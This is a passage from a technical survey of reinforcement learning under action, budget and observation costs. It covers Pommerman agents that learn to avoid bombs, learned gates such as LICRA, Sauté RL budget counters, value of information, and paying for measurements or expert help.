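p^8 − (1 − p^8) = 2p^8 − 1,

which is positive only when p is above about 0.92. The random agent's p is 0.6, so it does better by never bombing and settling for a draw. Under the agent's current policy, a bomb really does have a low value. The agent would have to learn to dodge before bombing paid, but it cannot practise dodging its own bombs if it never lays any.

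Scoring draws as −1 only partly removes the incentive to hide, because discounting shrinks later penalties. With γ = 0.999, a draw at step 800 counts as −0.45 at the start of the game, while a death at step 11 counts as −0.99.

### Wins the agent did not earn

Pommerman comes with a hand-written opponent called SimpleAgent, which finds paths, collects power-ups and lays bombs near other players, but sometimes blows itself up. The reward depends on who is still alive, not on who killed whom, so an agent that hides in a corner while its opponents blow themselves up can receive the full reward for a win. Training then reinforces what the agent did in that game, including not bombing.

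*Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) reports that it isn't hard to train an agent that beats SimpleAgent without laying any bombs. The agent stands diagonally next to SimpleAgent and blocks its escape, so SimpleAgent dies from its own bomb. The trick does not work against other kinds of opponent.

Team games add another source of unearned reward, because both teammates receive the same reward. An agent that does nothing is still rewarded if its teammate kills both opponents.

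The reward is therefore part of the problem. When opponents are prone to killing themselves, the reward favours hiding at least some of the time. Against opponents that never kill themselves, an agent that doesn't use bombs can at best draw, so if it can see the whole board and still doesn't use them, the problem is in how it learns.

### Removing the fatal moves

Gao, Kartal and co-workers isolated the learning problem by using opponents that never moved or laid bombs. The agent only had to blast through the walls, approach its opponents, bomb them and get away within 800 steps. It had to kill three opponents in the free-for-all game, or two in the team game, with a teammate's help.

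They trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization). In each round, the agent plays a batch of games with its current policy, and PPO then adjusts the probability of each action according to how the result compared with the network's estimate of the return. PPO also limits the size of each update. In these experiments, its objective gave no added benefit for changing an action's probability by more than about 10% per round, for example from 20% to 22%.

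The researchers added several shaped rewards:

- 0.001 for entering a cell the agent had not visited recently
- 0.01 for a power-up
- 0.01 for destroying a wooden wall
- 0.5 for killing an opponent, and −0.5 for killing a teammate

PPO never succeeded in 400,000 games, played over five days in 5,000 rounds of 80. The paper describes the shaped rewards as part of training in general, so these runs presumably included them, but the rewards were probably too small. An agent's first bomb can destroy at most four walls, for 0.04 points, and may uncover a power-up or two. A 40% risk of losing a whole point lowers the expected reward by 0.4. A wall reward ten times larger could balance that risk, but then destroying ten walls would earn as much as winning.

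The remedy was action pruning. Before each move, a short program works out where each of the six actions would leave the agent and finds the smallest number of steps from there to a cell that no bomb can reach. If the agent could not reach such a cell before the first explosion that would hit it, the program removes the action. It also removes the option of laying a bomb when the agent could not escape the blast. In the corridor, once the bomb is down, pruning leaves only the move that leads to safety at each step.

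When the whole board is visible and the bombs and opponents stay still, pruning never removes an optimal move. In the team game, the program treats cells outside the agent's view as walls.

With pruning, PPO learned to beat the static opponents in both versions of the game. The trained networks then played against SimpleAgent, which they had not trained against, in three trials of 100 games for each version. Against three SimpleAgents, the agent won 40 to 43 games per trial, while a player only as strong as SimpleAgent would win about 25. In teams of two, it won 65 to 76 games per trial.

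Pruning changes what happens to the agent after it lays a bomb and leaves the reward unchanged. The agent's experience then includes explosions it survived, walls that opened and opponents that died. PPO still has to learn when a bomb is useful. The method requires explicit rules for how the resource works, which are easy to write for bombs in Pommerman and much harder to write for a resource such as a drug or a phone call.

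### Opponents that cannot kill themselves

Skynet, an agent from the same researchers, used a simpler filter of this kind and came second among the learning agents in a 2018 team competition. The researchers first trained it against static opponents and then against opponents that moved randomly, avoided explosions and never laid bombs. Since these opponents could not kill themselves, Skynet could win only through its own actions. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same precaution in an experiment on learning from expert games.

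Removing the opponents' bombs made the reward more accurate without changing its formula, but it made wins rarer. Skynet won about 70% of its games against static opponents but never reached 20% against moving ones. Nearly all the remaining games were draws, which earned 0 and so gave the agent little to learn from.

The researchers also changed one rule in SimpleAgent, so that it laid a bomb only when the bomb was certain to kill an opponent. This rule is a gate, a separate decision about whether to spend at all, and it made SimpleAgent much harder to beat. Skynet won about 70% of its games against teams of ordinary SimpleAgents, but only about 10% against teams of the modified version. Many of the other games were draws, so the rule seems to have been better at preventing losses than at producing wins.

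### Learning from a player that can dodge

An agent can also learn to survive its bombs by copying a player that already does. In *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019) used tree search as that player. Before each move, the search simulates sequences of actions, returning more often to those that turn out well, and then picks the action it has tried most.

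The experiments used a smaller, 8-by-8 board with two players. The training algorithm, A3C, runs many copies of the agent in parallel that all update one shared network. In one of the copies, the search chose the moves and the network learned to predict them, while also learning from reward as usual.

With 75 simulations per move, the search rarely killed itself but often failed to beat a static opponent. In 200 games, it won 88, drew 108 and killed itself in 4. Even so, agents that learned partly from the search improved faster than agents trained with A3C alone. Against the game's rule-based opponent, they also ended up with higher average rewards than A3C alone (−0.27) or the search alone (−0.23).

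Doubling the number of simulations improved the search slightly but did not help the agents. The researchers think this is because a slower search supplies fewer moves to copy. Early in training, the agents probably needed safe moves from the search more than good tactics. Copying the search helped less than pruning did, since on this small board A3C alone already did better than the search against a static opponent.

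Copying can also replace learning from reward. Resnick and colleagues trained agents to imitate SimpleAgent, and the agents matched its win rate of about 20% in the free-for-all game. Four equal players each win less than 25% of games because many games are draws. The trained agents lay bombs from the start, but imitation alone is unlikely to make them better than the player they copy.

### An agent that forgot how to bomb

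In *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019) recorded 50,000 games played by SimpleAgents and trained a network to copy the moves. They then tried to improve on imitation by training two versions of this network with PPO, for 100,000 team games each.

One version received only ordinary PPO training. It could use bombs at the start but gradually lost the skill. By the end, it laid no bombs, even to break down walls, and never left its own quarter of the board. The researchers named it Cautious. It won mostly when opponents killed themselves or its teammate killed them.

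An agent that never bombed was hard to beat. Cautious won 15% of its games against the imitation agent it had started from, lost 1% and drew 84%. Its opponents presumably lost mainly because their own bombs killed them.

The imitation agent had copied SimpleAgent's bombing but was not good at surviving explosions. A filter that blocked moves into flames reduced its loss rate against SimpleAgent from 42% to 10%. Without the filter, laying fewer bombs was probably the easiest way for PPO to keep the agent alive. Draws scored the same as losses, but a living agent could still win if its opponents died first. Imitation gave the agent experience of bombing, but ordinary training then removed the habit because bombing was still not worthwhile for this agent.

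The other version kept the skill. It first played 10,000 games that trained only its estimates of future reward, then 10,000 against static opponents, 20,000 against SimpleAgents that could not lay bombs, and 60,000 against normal SimpleAgents. Opponents without bombs cannot break out of their corners, so the agent had to blast its way to them.

The researchers also changed the reward. The agent received −1 if both opponents survived, 0.5 if one died and 1 if both died. Its teammate blew itself up at the start of every game, so the agent got no credit for a teammate's kills. Filters also corrected some of the agent's moves in some of the training games.

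So much changed at once that it is difficult to say which change kept the agent bombing, but the new reward and the sequence of opponents both seem to have helped. In two further runs, an agent with the new reward but no sequence of opponents learned slowly, and one with the sequence but without the new reward got worse when it met the SimpleAgents that could not bomb.

The final results against SimpleAgent make reinforcement learning look less effective. The table's two filters stop the agent from moving into flames and interrupt pointless back-and-forth movement.

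| Agent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Imitation, then PPO | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| Imitation, with both filters | 76% | 13% | 12% |
| Imitation, then PPO, with both filters | 78% | 9% | 14% |

PPO added about 2 percentage points to the win rate, and the filters added more than 40. The staged training kept the agent from forgetting how to bomb, but most of its success in these games came from the filters, which were hand-written rules still active while it played.

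### Paying for bombs until the agent can win

Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, changed the reward more directly. Their agent earned 0.005 for every bomb it laid and 0.1 for every power-up. These exploration rewards gradually gave way to a game reward of 1 for each dead opponent, −1 for dying and −1 for a draw. The total reward was

α × exploration reward + (1 − α) × game reward, with α = 1 − tanh(1.2x),

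where x is the average number of opponents that die per game, from 0 to 2. At the beginning x is 0 and α is 1, so the agent is paid for laying bombs and receives no penalty for dying. It still has some reason to dodge, because a dead agent collects no more power-ups. Once one opponent dies per game on average, α is down to 0.17, and at two it is 0.02.

A permanent payment for each bomb could lead to overuse, like a large spray bonus for the warehouse robot. Here the payment shrinks as the agent improves and grows again if its performance drops against a harder opponent. The agent trained first against static opponents, then against ones that moved and dodged, and finally against ones that also laid bombs. When the exploration reward faded on a fixed schedule, the agent got through the first stage but never the second. Its performance dropped when the opponents began to move, and by then the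 schedule could not restore the incentive to explore. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned schedule might have worked.

The exploration reward was zero by the end of this sequence. The agent then played 200 million more steps against copies of itself and the earlier opponents, with only the game reward. It then won 98.85% of its games against the standard baseline and 96.23% against Skynet. These results can't be attributed to the bomb reward alone, because it was only one part of the training.

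The same agent won only 30% of games against dypm, which plans by tree search, and less than 9% against each of five other agents that used search or communicated with their teammates. Planning has an advantage in a game where an agent can calculate whether it will escape an explosion. However, Weil, Czech and colleagues (2023), in *Know your Enemy*, estimate that an exhaustive search of the ten steps before a new bomb explodes would mean examining about 10^31 states, because all four players can act at every step. They made the search manageable by predicting the opponents' moves instead of trying all of them.

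Their agents received a reward only for the result of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Search improved their play considerably, but one agent that had started from demonstrations still became more passive as training continued, so search evidently did not remove the tendency to play safe.

*CATArena* (2025) asked language models to write programs that play Pommerman. Almost all the programs failed. Some wandered around without laying bombs, some blew themselves up, and others stood still. No reward had taught these programs to avoid bombs, although they behaved like badly trained agents. At least some of the inactivity came from bugs, and the programs were only 100 to 400 lines long, while a competent human solution takes about 1,000. The models included GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so the result reflects how well language models could code in 2025.

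## Rationing fuel in simulated driving and landing

The gate that made SimpleAgent harder to beat was a hand-written rule. In *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) designed an agent that learns its gate. Their method, LICRA (Learnable Impulse Control Reinforcement Algorithm), which they revised in 2023, trains two policies. The action policy proposes an action, such as braking at 40% of full strength, and the gate determines whether the agent carries it out or does nothing. The researchers tested LICRA on simulated driving, landing and investing, with a penalty for each action.

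### Fixed and proportional costs

How an agent should economize depends on how the penalty for an action grows with its size. In the mountain car task, a push of force a reduced the reward by 0.1a², so tiny pushes lost almost no reward. An investor who pays a broker the same fee for every order can save on fees only by placing fewer orders.

Suppose a car has to gain one unit of speed, and a push of size a adds a units.

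| Cost of each push | One push of 1 | Ten pushes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared: a² | 1 | 0.1 |
| Proportional: a | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed: 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Fixed plus squared: 0.5 + a² | 1.5 | 5.1 |

A squared penalty favours many small pushes, a fixed penalty per push favours one large push, and a proportional penalty favours neither. If a push of size a incurs a penalty of K + a², the total penalty for n equal pushes that add up to 1 is nK + 1/n, which is lowest when n is about 1/√K. The car should therefore push five times if K is 0.04, twice if K is 0.25, and once if K is 1.

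Impulse control is the branch of control theory that deals with fixed charges, and it has many uses in finance. The system runs by itself most of the time, and the controller chooses when to intervene and by how much. An investor who pays a fee per trade leaves the portfolio alone until it has drifted far enough to justify the fee. Economists call a seller's fixed cost of changing prices a menu cost and use it to explain why prices stay the same for long periods.

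*New Modelling and Solution Frameworks for Multiple Objectives, Decomposability and Impulsivity* (2026) defines an intervention in the strict sense as an instant change to the state, and the controller can make several in the same instant. In LICRA's looser version, the agent takes at most one action per time step, and the action affects the next state in the usual way.

### When an action is worth its charge

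A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow it. For LICRA, it is the larger of two terms:

V(s) = max{ max over a of [R(s, a) − c(s, a) + γE V(s′)], R(s, 0) + γE V(s′) }.

The first term is the return from taking the best available action, after subtracting its cost c. The second is the return from doing nothing. E is the average over the possible next states s′, which depend on the choice. The agent should act when the first term is at least as large as the second. The warehouse robot also compares spending with not spending, but this agent must first find the best way to spend.

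Suppose a car is gaining on a slower one. It receives a reward of 0.3 on this step whatever it does. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and braking with strength a carries a penalty of 0.5 + a².

| Choice | Cost | Value of next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0 | 4.0 | 3.90 |
| Brake at 0.2 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 3.81 |
| Brake at 0.4 | 0.66 | 5.0 | 4.14 |
| Brake at 0.8 | 1.14 | 5.2 | 3.84 |

The car should brake, because the best braking strength, 0.4, gives a total of 4.14, compared with 3.90 for coasting. Braking gently is worse than coasting because it incurs the full fixed charge for a small benefit. If the fixed charge rose above 0.74 and the later values stayed the same, the car should coast.

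The gate's right decision also depends on how good the action policy is. If the action policy still proposes braking at 0.2 or 0.8, the gate should stay closed. An agent in Pommerman was likewise better off not laying bombs until it could dodge them. LICRA trains the action policy only on steps when the gate is open, so a gate that closes too early can lead to the non-use trap.

Mguni and colleagues proved that a simple version of LICRA that estimates action values converges to the best pair of policies. They also proved convergence when those values are approximated linearly, although the result may be some distance from the best solution. The proofs do not cover the neural networks that drove the car and landed the spacecraft.

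### Why an ordinary policy keeps paying

A standard policy for continuous actions outputs an average push and adds random noise from a bell curve, so the push has zero probability of being exactly 0. If each nonzero push incurs a fixed penalty of 0.5, the car therefore loses at least 50 points of reward over 100 steps, however small the pushes are. Switching off the noise after training avoids the penalty only when the network's average push is exactly 0.

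Training only weakly drives the policy towards zero. Reducing a push from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers its penalty from 0.51 to 0.5001. The remaining 0.5 disappears only when the push reaches zero, so small adjustments never reveal that reduction.

Retailers face the same jump in cost when they pay a fixed charge for each shipment. *Policy Optimization in Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Action Spaces via Mixed Gradients* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2026) splits the retailer's decision into whether to order and how much. LICRA's gate splits driving decisions the same way. Mguni and colleagues compared the gate only with standard algorithms, so they did not test the simpler remedy of rounding very small pushes down to zero.

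### How much the gate helped

In the driving task, a car on a simulated highway had to avoid other vehicles while keeping up a reasonable speed. Each acceleration or braking action a, between −1 and 1, carried a penalty of K + a². In the landing task, a spacecraft earned 100 points for a soft landing and lost 5 each time it fired an engine, so twenty firings cancelled out the landing reward.

The investment task lasted 75 steps. On each step the agent could move 10% of its risky holdings into a safe asset, move 10% of its safe holdings into the risky one, or do nothing. Each move cost 1, and the agent's final reward was twice the square root of its wealth.

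In one setup, the researchers trained both the gate and the action policy with PPO, the algorithm that struggled in Pommerman. In the other, they trained the gate with SAC (soft actor-critic), which reuses stored experience, and the action policy with PPO.

| Task | PPO alone | PPO with a PPO gate | SAC alone | PPO with a SAC gate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.24 | 2.63 | 0.37 | 1.75 | 5 |
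| Landing | 49.77 | 58.84 | 61.20 | 98.03 | 6 |
| Investment | 19.60 | 26.40 | – | – | 20 |

The gate improved PPO on all three tasks, but by very different amounts. In the landing task, PPO with a PPO gate still scored slightly below SAC alone. The highest landing score came from combining a SAC gate with PPO actions. This version differs from SAC alone in both the gate and the algorithm that chooses actions, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the gate's effect. Five or six runs are also few for algorithms whose results vary from run to run.

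Mguni and colleagues say one likely reason for the gap is that an ordinary policy never outputs exactly zero. This explanation fits only the driving result. The other two tasks had a short list of actions that included doing nothing, so ordinary agents could avoid the charge at any time.

The gate probably helped there partly by making the agent act less from the start. An untrained investor that picks at random among the three options trades on two thirds of the steps and pays about 50 in fees. Adding a gate that opens half the time reduces this to one third of the steps and about 25 in fees.

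The version with a SAC gate also learned to land fastest and scored highest when actions carried no penalty, so avoiding penalties cannot fully explain its advantage. The researchers argue that a gate narrows the problem because the agent has to learn good actions only in the states where it acts.

In the driving simulation, a car had to stop within a marked stretch of a 500-unit lane. The gate gave PPO a large advantage when the stretch was 50 units long. The advantage shrank as the stretch grew, but some remained when the stretch covered the whole lane.

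Another driving test had three zones with increasing penalties for going too slowly. The car lost speed unless it accelerated, and each acceleration of size a cost K + a². Suppose one acceleration of 0.5 is enough to keep up speed through a zone, and the penalties are 1, 2 and 4. If K is 0.5, accelerating costs 0.75 and is worthwhile in every zone. If K is 1.5, it is worthwhile only in the last two, and if K is 3, only in the last.

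LICRA's agent behaved much like this over five runs. As K rose, it gave priority to the zones with the highest penalties.

### Counting the actions that remain

When a designer wants to limit the number of actions rather than penalize each one, Mguni and colleagues add a counter to the state. It starts at n, the number of actions allowed, and falls by one with each action. Once it drops below zero, the agent receives a large penalty on every step in place of its normal reward.

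Whether a lander should fire its engine depends on how many firings it has left, as with the warehouse robot's charges. Suppose it has two more opportunities to fire, the first worth 4 points and the second worth 10. With two firings left, it should use both and earn 14 points. With only one left, it should wait for the second opportunity and earn 10.

An agent that cannot see the counter has to treat the two cases alike. If the cases are equally common and overspending carries a 100-point penalty, its best policy is to wait and fire once, which earns 10 points. An agent that can see the counter averages 12.

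The same approach works for fuel. In a version of the driving task, each action used fuel in proportion to its strength, and running out brought a large penalty. LICRA learned the task, while most of the standard algorithms learned nothing. One standard algorithm, designed for problems with constraints, did equally well in some runs but learned more slowly and less reliably.

The researchers suspect that ordinary agents used up their fuel while exploring, whereas LICRA's agent could explore by coasting. The delivery cars that emptied their loads before reaching the top of the hill had a similar problem.

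### What it takes to guarantee a budget

The counter comes from Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*. Their budget can limit any cost that builds up during an episode, such as how long and how far a pendulum swings into a forbidden range of angles. They add the remaining budget to the state and replace the normal cost with a large one after the agent exceeds the budget. This changes only the environment, so it works with any learning algorithm.

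Many earlier methods enforce a budget only on average, so an agent can exceed it in some episodes and make up for it in others. An average limit is good enough when the same penalty on resource use applies to many cases, as with health workers' calls, but not when a fuel tank can run empty. Sootla and colleagues wanted the agent to stay within budget with probability one.

Their guarantee applies when the penalty for overspending is infinite and the best policy still has a finite expected cost. Any chance of overspending would make the expected cost infinite, so the best policy must have none. The condition fails if every policy has some chance of overspending. A lander with a limited number of firings can always stop firing, but a pendulum may swing into the forbidden range on its own.

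In practice the penalty has to be finite. Sootla and colleagues proved that as the penalty grows, the best achievable results approach those for an infinite penalty. The proof assumes that costs are bounded and non-negative, that the set of actions is closed and bounded, and that costs and transitions meet certain continuity conditions.

With any fixed, finite penalty, taking a small risk of overspending can still raise the agent's expected score. If overspending loses 200 points in total, a 0.1% chance of it lowers the expected score by 0.2 points, so the agent should accept that chance for a gain of 0.3. LICRA's penalty is also finite, which qualifies the paper's claim that the method keeps to a budget with probability one. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that training finds the best policy, or prevent the agent from overspending while it learns.

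The method nevertheless stayed within budget in every test episode when the researchers applied it to three algorithms on the task of swinging up a pendulum. They trained each algorithm five times and tested each resulting policy in 100 episodes. A few episodes went over budget in a harder task, which involved using dozens of sensor readings to steer a robot around hazards.

On a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes in which the agent overspent. At 10,000 or more, some overspending returned, probably because a penalty so much larger than the ordinary costs, which lay between 0 and 1, caused numerical problems.

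When the researchers hid the remaining budget from the double-pendulum agent, it left much of the budget unspent and did worse at its task, like the lander that could not see its counter. Hiding the budget did little harm on the single pendulum, where all the test episodes began from nearly the same position, so the agent had spent a similar amount by the same point in each episode. A designer who tests an agent from only one starting point could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't need the counter.

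Letting the agent see its budget also allowed one policy to work under several limits. The researchers trained an agent with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it then kept to budgets of 40, 60 and 80 without further training.

### Gates on harder tasks

Work from 2026 supports separating the decision to act from the choice of action, but agents that learn both from scratch have had mixed results. A gate that decides whether to act is easier to learn when it controls a policy that already works.

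In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) added a second policy to trained policies. The second policy could either let the first one act or wait for several steps. In Pong and in balancing a pole on a cart, the combined agent kept its perfect score while waiting well over half the time. In Pong, it learned this in about 250,000 steps, while an agent learning both to play and to wait from scratch usually needed more than 600,000. Some language models use a similar gate to decide when to reason at length.

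Watson and colleagues rank task reward above making fewer decisions, which avoids the need to set a penalty for each decision. The agent first finds the actions whose expected task reward is within a small tolerance of the best. From these, it picks the one that should lead to the fewest further decisions. This eliminates decisions that contribute nothing to the task, but the agent cannot accept a slightly slower landing to save a lot of fuel. The researchers expect the method to work well only when the agent sees the full state, such as how much longer a pot of soup needs to cook.

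A penalty for using a resource lets an agent weigh that use against performance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Enhanced Event-Triggered Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026), a learned gate decides when an existing controller should recalculate the movements of a soft robotic arm. Raising the penalty for recalculating made the gate trigger less often, and the arm still followed its path about as accurately as before.

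Agents can also learn timing and control together if they have a backup controller. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to choose a control signal and how long to hold it. The backup took over whenever a short forecast showed danger. The hardest task was keeping a simulated four-rotor drone, described by 12 state variables, stable in three dimensions. The agent waited an average of 0.302 seconds between decisions, 94% of the longest wait allowed, and never needed the backup in testing.

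A conventional controller that acted equally often, but at regular intervals, crashed the drone within two decisions. The agent's success therefore depended on when it acted, not just on acting less often. On three simpler systems, agents trained without the backup had shorter waits and less stable control.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. PPO failed even on a simple pendulum, where it waited about 0.09 seconds at best, compared with 0.397 seconds for an algorithm that stores and reuses experience. Haroon and colleagues think reusing experience makes it easier to learn from rare, heavy penalties.

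PPO also falls behind in inventory control as the number of products grows. Alvo and colleagues improved on PPO by directly calculating how each order quantity affects later costs, which requires a simulator with known equations. Their method still learns the yes-or-no decision to order by trial and error.

They also proved that once the yes-or-no decisions are close to the best available, the designer can calculate how to adjust the quantities while almost ignoring their effect on later yes-or-no decisions. Training a gate and an action policy separately is therefore more reasonable late in training than at the start. *OR-Transformer* (2026), which handles up to 1,000 items, also uses separate networks to decide whether to order and how much.

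Learning both parts from scratch failed in a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control* (Ikemoto, Maruyama and Hashimoto, 2026) tested a design similar to LICRA in which the gate controlled whether the dose changed or stayed the same every three minutes. The agent earned 1 point for each step the patient's glucose was in the target range and lost 0, 0.1 or 0.5 points for each change of dose.

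Training counted as a failure if, on average, the patient's glucose reached an extreme level before 90% of a 48-hour test had passed. The learned gate failed for nine of ten virtual patients at every penalty, with four training runs for each. It failed for all ten when changing the dose was free, so the action cost was not the main problem. Ordinary PPO without a gate also failed for nine.

A hand-written trigger worked much better. It let the agent choose a new dose only after glucose had changed by a threshold amount since the last decision. When the agent could set this threshold between 15 and 25 mg/dL, and earned a bonus for leaving the dose alone while glucose was in range, training succeeded for all ten patients with over 90% fewer dose changes. With the threshold fixed at 25 mg/dL and the same reward as ordinary PPO, training succeeded for nine.

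Ikemoto and colleagues suggest that learning the timing and the dose together was too difficult, especially with so little information. The agent saw only the current glucose reading and the previous dose, although food still in the stomach and insulin still under the skin also affect later glucose levels. With the trigger, the agent had to learn only the decisions that followed a substantial change in glucose.

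## Paying to observe the environment

The agent dosing insulin received a new glucose reading every three minutes at no cost. *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023) lists fields where observing can be expensive, including materials design, medicine, and deep-sea and planetary exploration. A chemist, for example, may need costly equipment to find out what heating has done to a sample.

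On each step, an agent in this setting picks a control action, such as adding heat, and decides whether to pay to measure the result. Without a measurement, it has to choose its next action using what it already knows.

### When a measurement is worth its price

The value of information is the return an agent can expect if it decides after seeing a measurement, minus the return it can expect if it decides now. The concept comes from the decision theory of the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models that can ask their users questions. They write the value of a question as

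Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent's belief b is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states, and V(b) is the expected return of the best action under that belief. Each possible answer y has probability p(y) and would change the belief to b_y. The agent should ask if the average of V(b_y), weighted by p(y), exceeds V(b) by more than the penalty for asking.

Suppose the warehouse robot's camera stays off unless the robot requests a picture, which lowers its reward by 0.5 and always shows correctly whether there is a fire. If p is the probability of fire, spraying without looking earns −p − 3(1 − p) on average, and doing nothing earns −10p. A robot with a picture sprays only when there is a fire, so it earns −p on average before the 0.5 is subtracted. The picture is therefore worth 9p to a robot that would otherwise do nothing, and 3(1 − p) to one that would otherwise spray.

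| Probability of fire | Best action without a picture | Value of a picture | Worth 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do nothing | 0.09 | No |
| 10% | Do nothing | 0.90 | Yes |
| 25% | Either | 2.25 | Yes |
| 50% | Spray | 1.50 | Yes |
| 90% | Spray | 0.30 | No |

The robot should buy a picture when the probability of a fire is between about 6% and 83%. A picture helps only if it might change what the robot does, so it is most valuable at 25%, where the two actions are equally good, even though uncertainty about the fire is greatest at 50%.

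Whether a picture is worth buying also depends on the stakes. If all four rewards were a tenth as large, a picture would never be worth more than 0.225, so the robot should never buy one. A common rule for language models is to ask a question whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold, and Dong and colleagues object that this ignores the stakes. They tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

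An agent needs to consider its own uncertainty when deciding whether to buy a picture, because the true state alone doesn't determine the right choice. Two robots in identical empty aisles should choose differently if only one has just heard an alarm. With the imperfect alarm described earlier, the robot should buy a picture only when the alarm sounds, because a fire is otherwise too unlikely to justify one. It then earns −0.28 a step, compared with −0.46 if it relies on the alarm alone and −0.6 if it buys a picture on every step.

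In this example, a picture is useful for only one step. Most measurements also help with later decisions, and some do harm. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, study cases where measuring may make later outcomes worse, such as a health app that surveys its users. They prove that measuring can still increase the return of the best policy.

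### Predicting the state instead of measuring it

Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) designed an agent that learns to predict the measurements it skips, described in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*. The agent works in environments with a limited number of distinct states, such as the squares of a grid, and keeps two tables. One holds action values for pairs of choices, such as "move right and measure" or "move right without measuring". The other counts how often each state has followed each combination of state and control action.

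On each step, the agent does the following:

1. It picks the pair with the highest value for the state it takes itself to be in, or sometimes a random pair.
2. It carries out the control action.
3. If the pair includes measuring, it pays, observes the new state and adds it to the counts. Otherwise, it draws a state at random in proportion to the counts.
4. It updates the value of the pair, using the reward minus any measurement cost.
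5. It continues as if the observed or drawn state were the true one.

For example, suppose moving right from square 3 has led to square 4 nine times and left the agent on square 3 once. If the agent then moves right without measuring, it assumes it is on square 4 with probability 0.9, but its reward depends on its actual square.

The counts are empty at first, so the agent needs a reason to measure. The researchers set the initial values of the pairs that include measuring slightly higher, typically by 0.1. As the agent incurs penalties for measuring, those values fall below those of the same actions without measuring.

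On a row of 11 squares where every move worked as intended, the agent replaced all its measurements with predictions in fewer than 30 episodes. On a larger grid representing a frozen lake with holes, it took an average of 18.5 steps and measured 10.5 times. A standard agent that measured on every step needed 14.0 steps, fewer than the new agent, but made more measurements.

The size of the head start affects how soon the agent begins to rely on its predictions. When moves along the row sometimes went the wrong way, an agent with a head start of only 0.005 stopped measuring before its predictions were good enough. It lost track of its position and needed extra steps and measurements as a result. On a slippery version of the lake, the researchers used a head start of 10, ten times the reward for reaching the goal.

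The agent can't easily correct for this itself, because it treats a predicted state exactly like a measured one. After five predictions in a row, the actual state may be far from the predicted one, but nothing in the agent's estimate reflects that.

### Measuring every second step

*Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to standard algorithms that use neural networks. It kept the paired choices but dropped the explicit prediction. An agent that skips a measurement receives the previous one again. Each measurement comes with a flag that is 1 if it is current and 0 if it is old, and the network has to learn how to act on old information.

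In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 point per step for up to 200 steps. If each measurement reduces the reward by c, an agent that balances perfectly and measures at every step earns 200 − 200c. To earn the full 200, an agent would have to balance the pole without ever measuring, which the researchers consider impossible without a model of how the pole moves.

The table gives the median of each run's best score across ten training runs. The last column is the points lost divided by the cost.

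| Cost per measurement | Score if always measuring | Median best score | Measurements in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 180 | 190.03 | About 100 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 180.07 | About 100 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 170.10 | About 100 |

At every price, the agent scored about halfway between the score for always measuring and the unreachable 200. It had learned to balance the pole while measuring only on every second step, but it kept measuring at that rate even when the price tripled.

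After the agent skips a measurement, it receives the previous one with the flag at 0. If it skips again, it receives the same input, so a policy with no memory or randomness will keep skipping until the episode ends. Such a policy can therefore only skip one measurement at a time or stop measuring altogether. The agent needs the age of its last measurement because its uncertainty grows with each step.

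A network with memory can keep track of this. At a cost of 0.3, such a network balanced the pole with only a few measurements per episode and scored higher than the agent without memory. But its results varied more from run to run, which lowered its average score considerably on harder tasks.

In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line, and loses 1 point per step. An agent that always measured would score about −71, −78 and −84 at the same three measurement costs, which implies episodes of about 65 steps. The trained agent beat these scores. At a cost of 0.2 per measurement, it measured on every second step for the first two thirds of the episode and more often as the tip approached the line.

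Bellinger and colleagues explain that the choice of action matters more near the goal. This looks more like selective measuring, although it saves only about 20 measurements, or 4 points. When landing a simulated spacecraft, the agent measured constantly at first, then every second step, and then not at all as it neared the ground.

### Paying for expert help

An agent can also give up some reward to have a person or a more capable model tell it what to do. *Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) adds a gate to an agent already trained to search simulated homes for objects. On each step, the gate reads the agent's internal memory and determines whether the agent or an expert chooses the next move. The reward falls by 10 points for failing the task, by 1 for the first request for help, and by 0.01 for each step the expert takes.

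The agent therefore loses 1.17 points for 17 expert steps, about the average per episode. Ignoring discounting, those steps are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of failure by more than 11.7 percentage points. The agent succeeded 52% of the time on its own and 86% of the time when the expert took about 13% of the steps.

People differ in how much they mind being interrupted, so the researchers trained a single gate to serve many preferences. They varied the penalty for failure from 1 to 30 between episodes, kept the penalties for help fixed, and gave the gate the current failure penalty as an input. Asking for help can't be worthwhile when the failure penalty is 1, because the first request carries the same penalty as failing. With a failure penalty of 30, seventeen expert steps are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of failure by about 4 percentage points.

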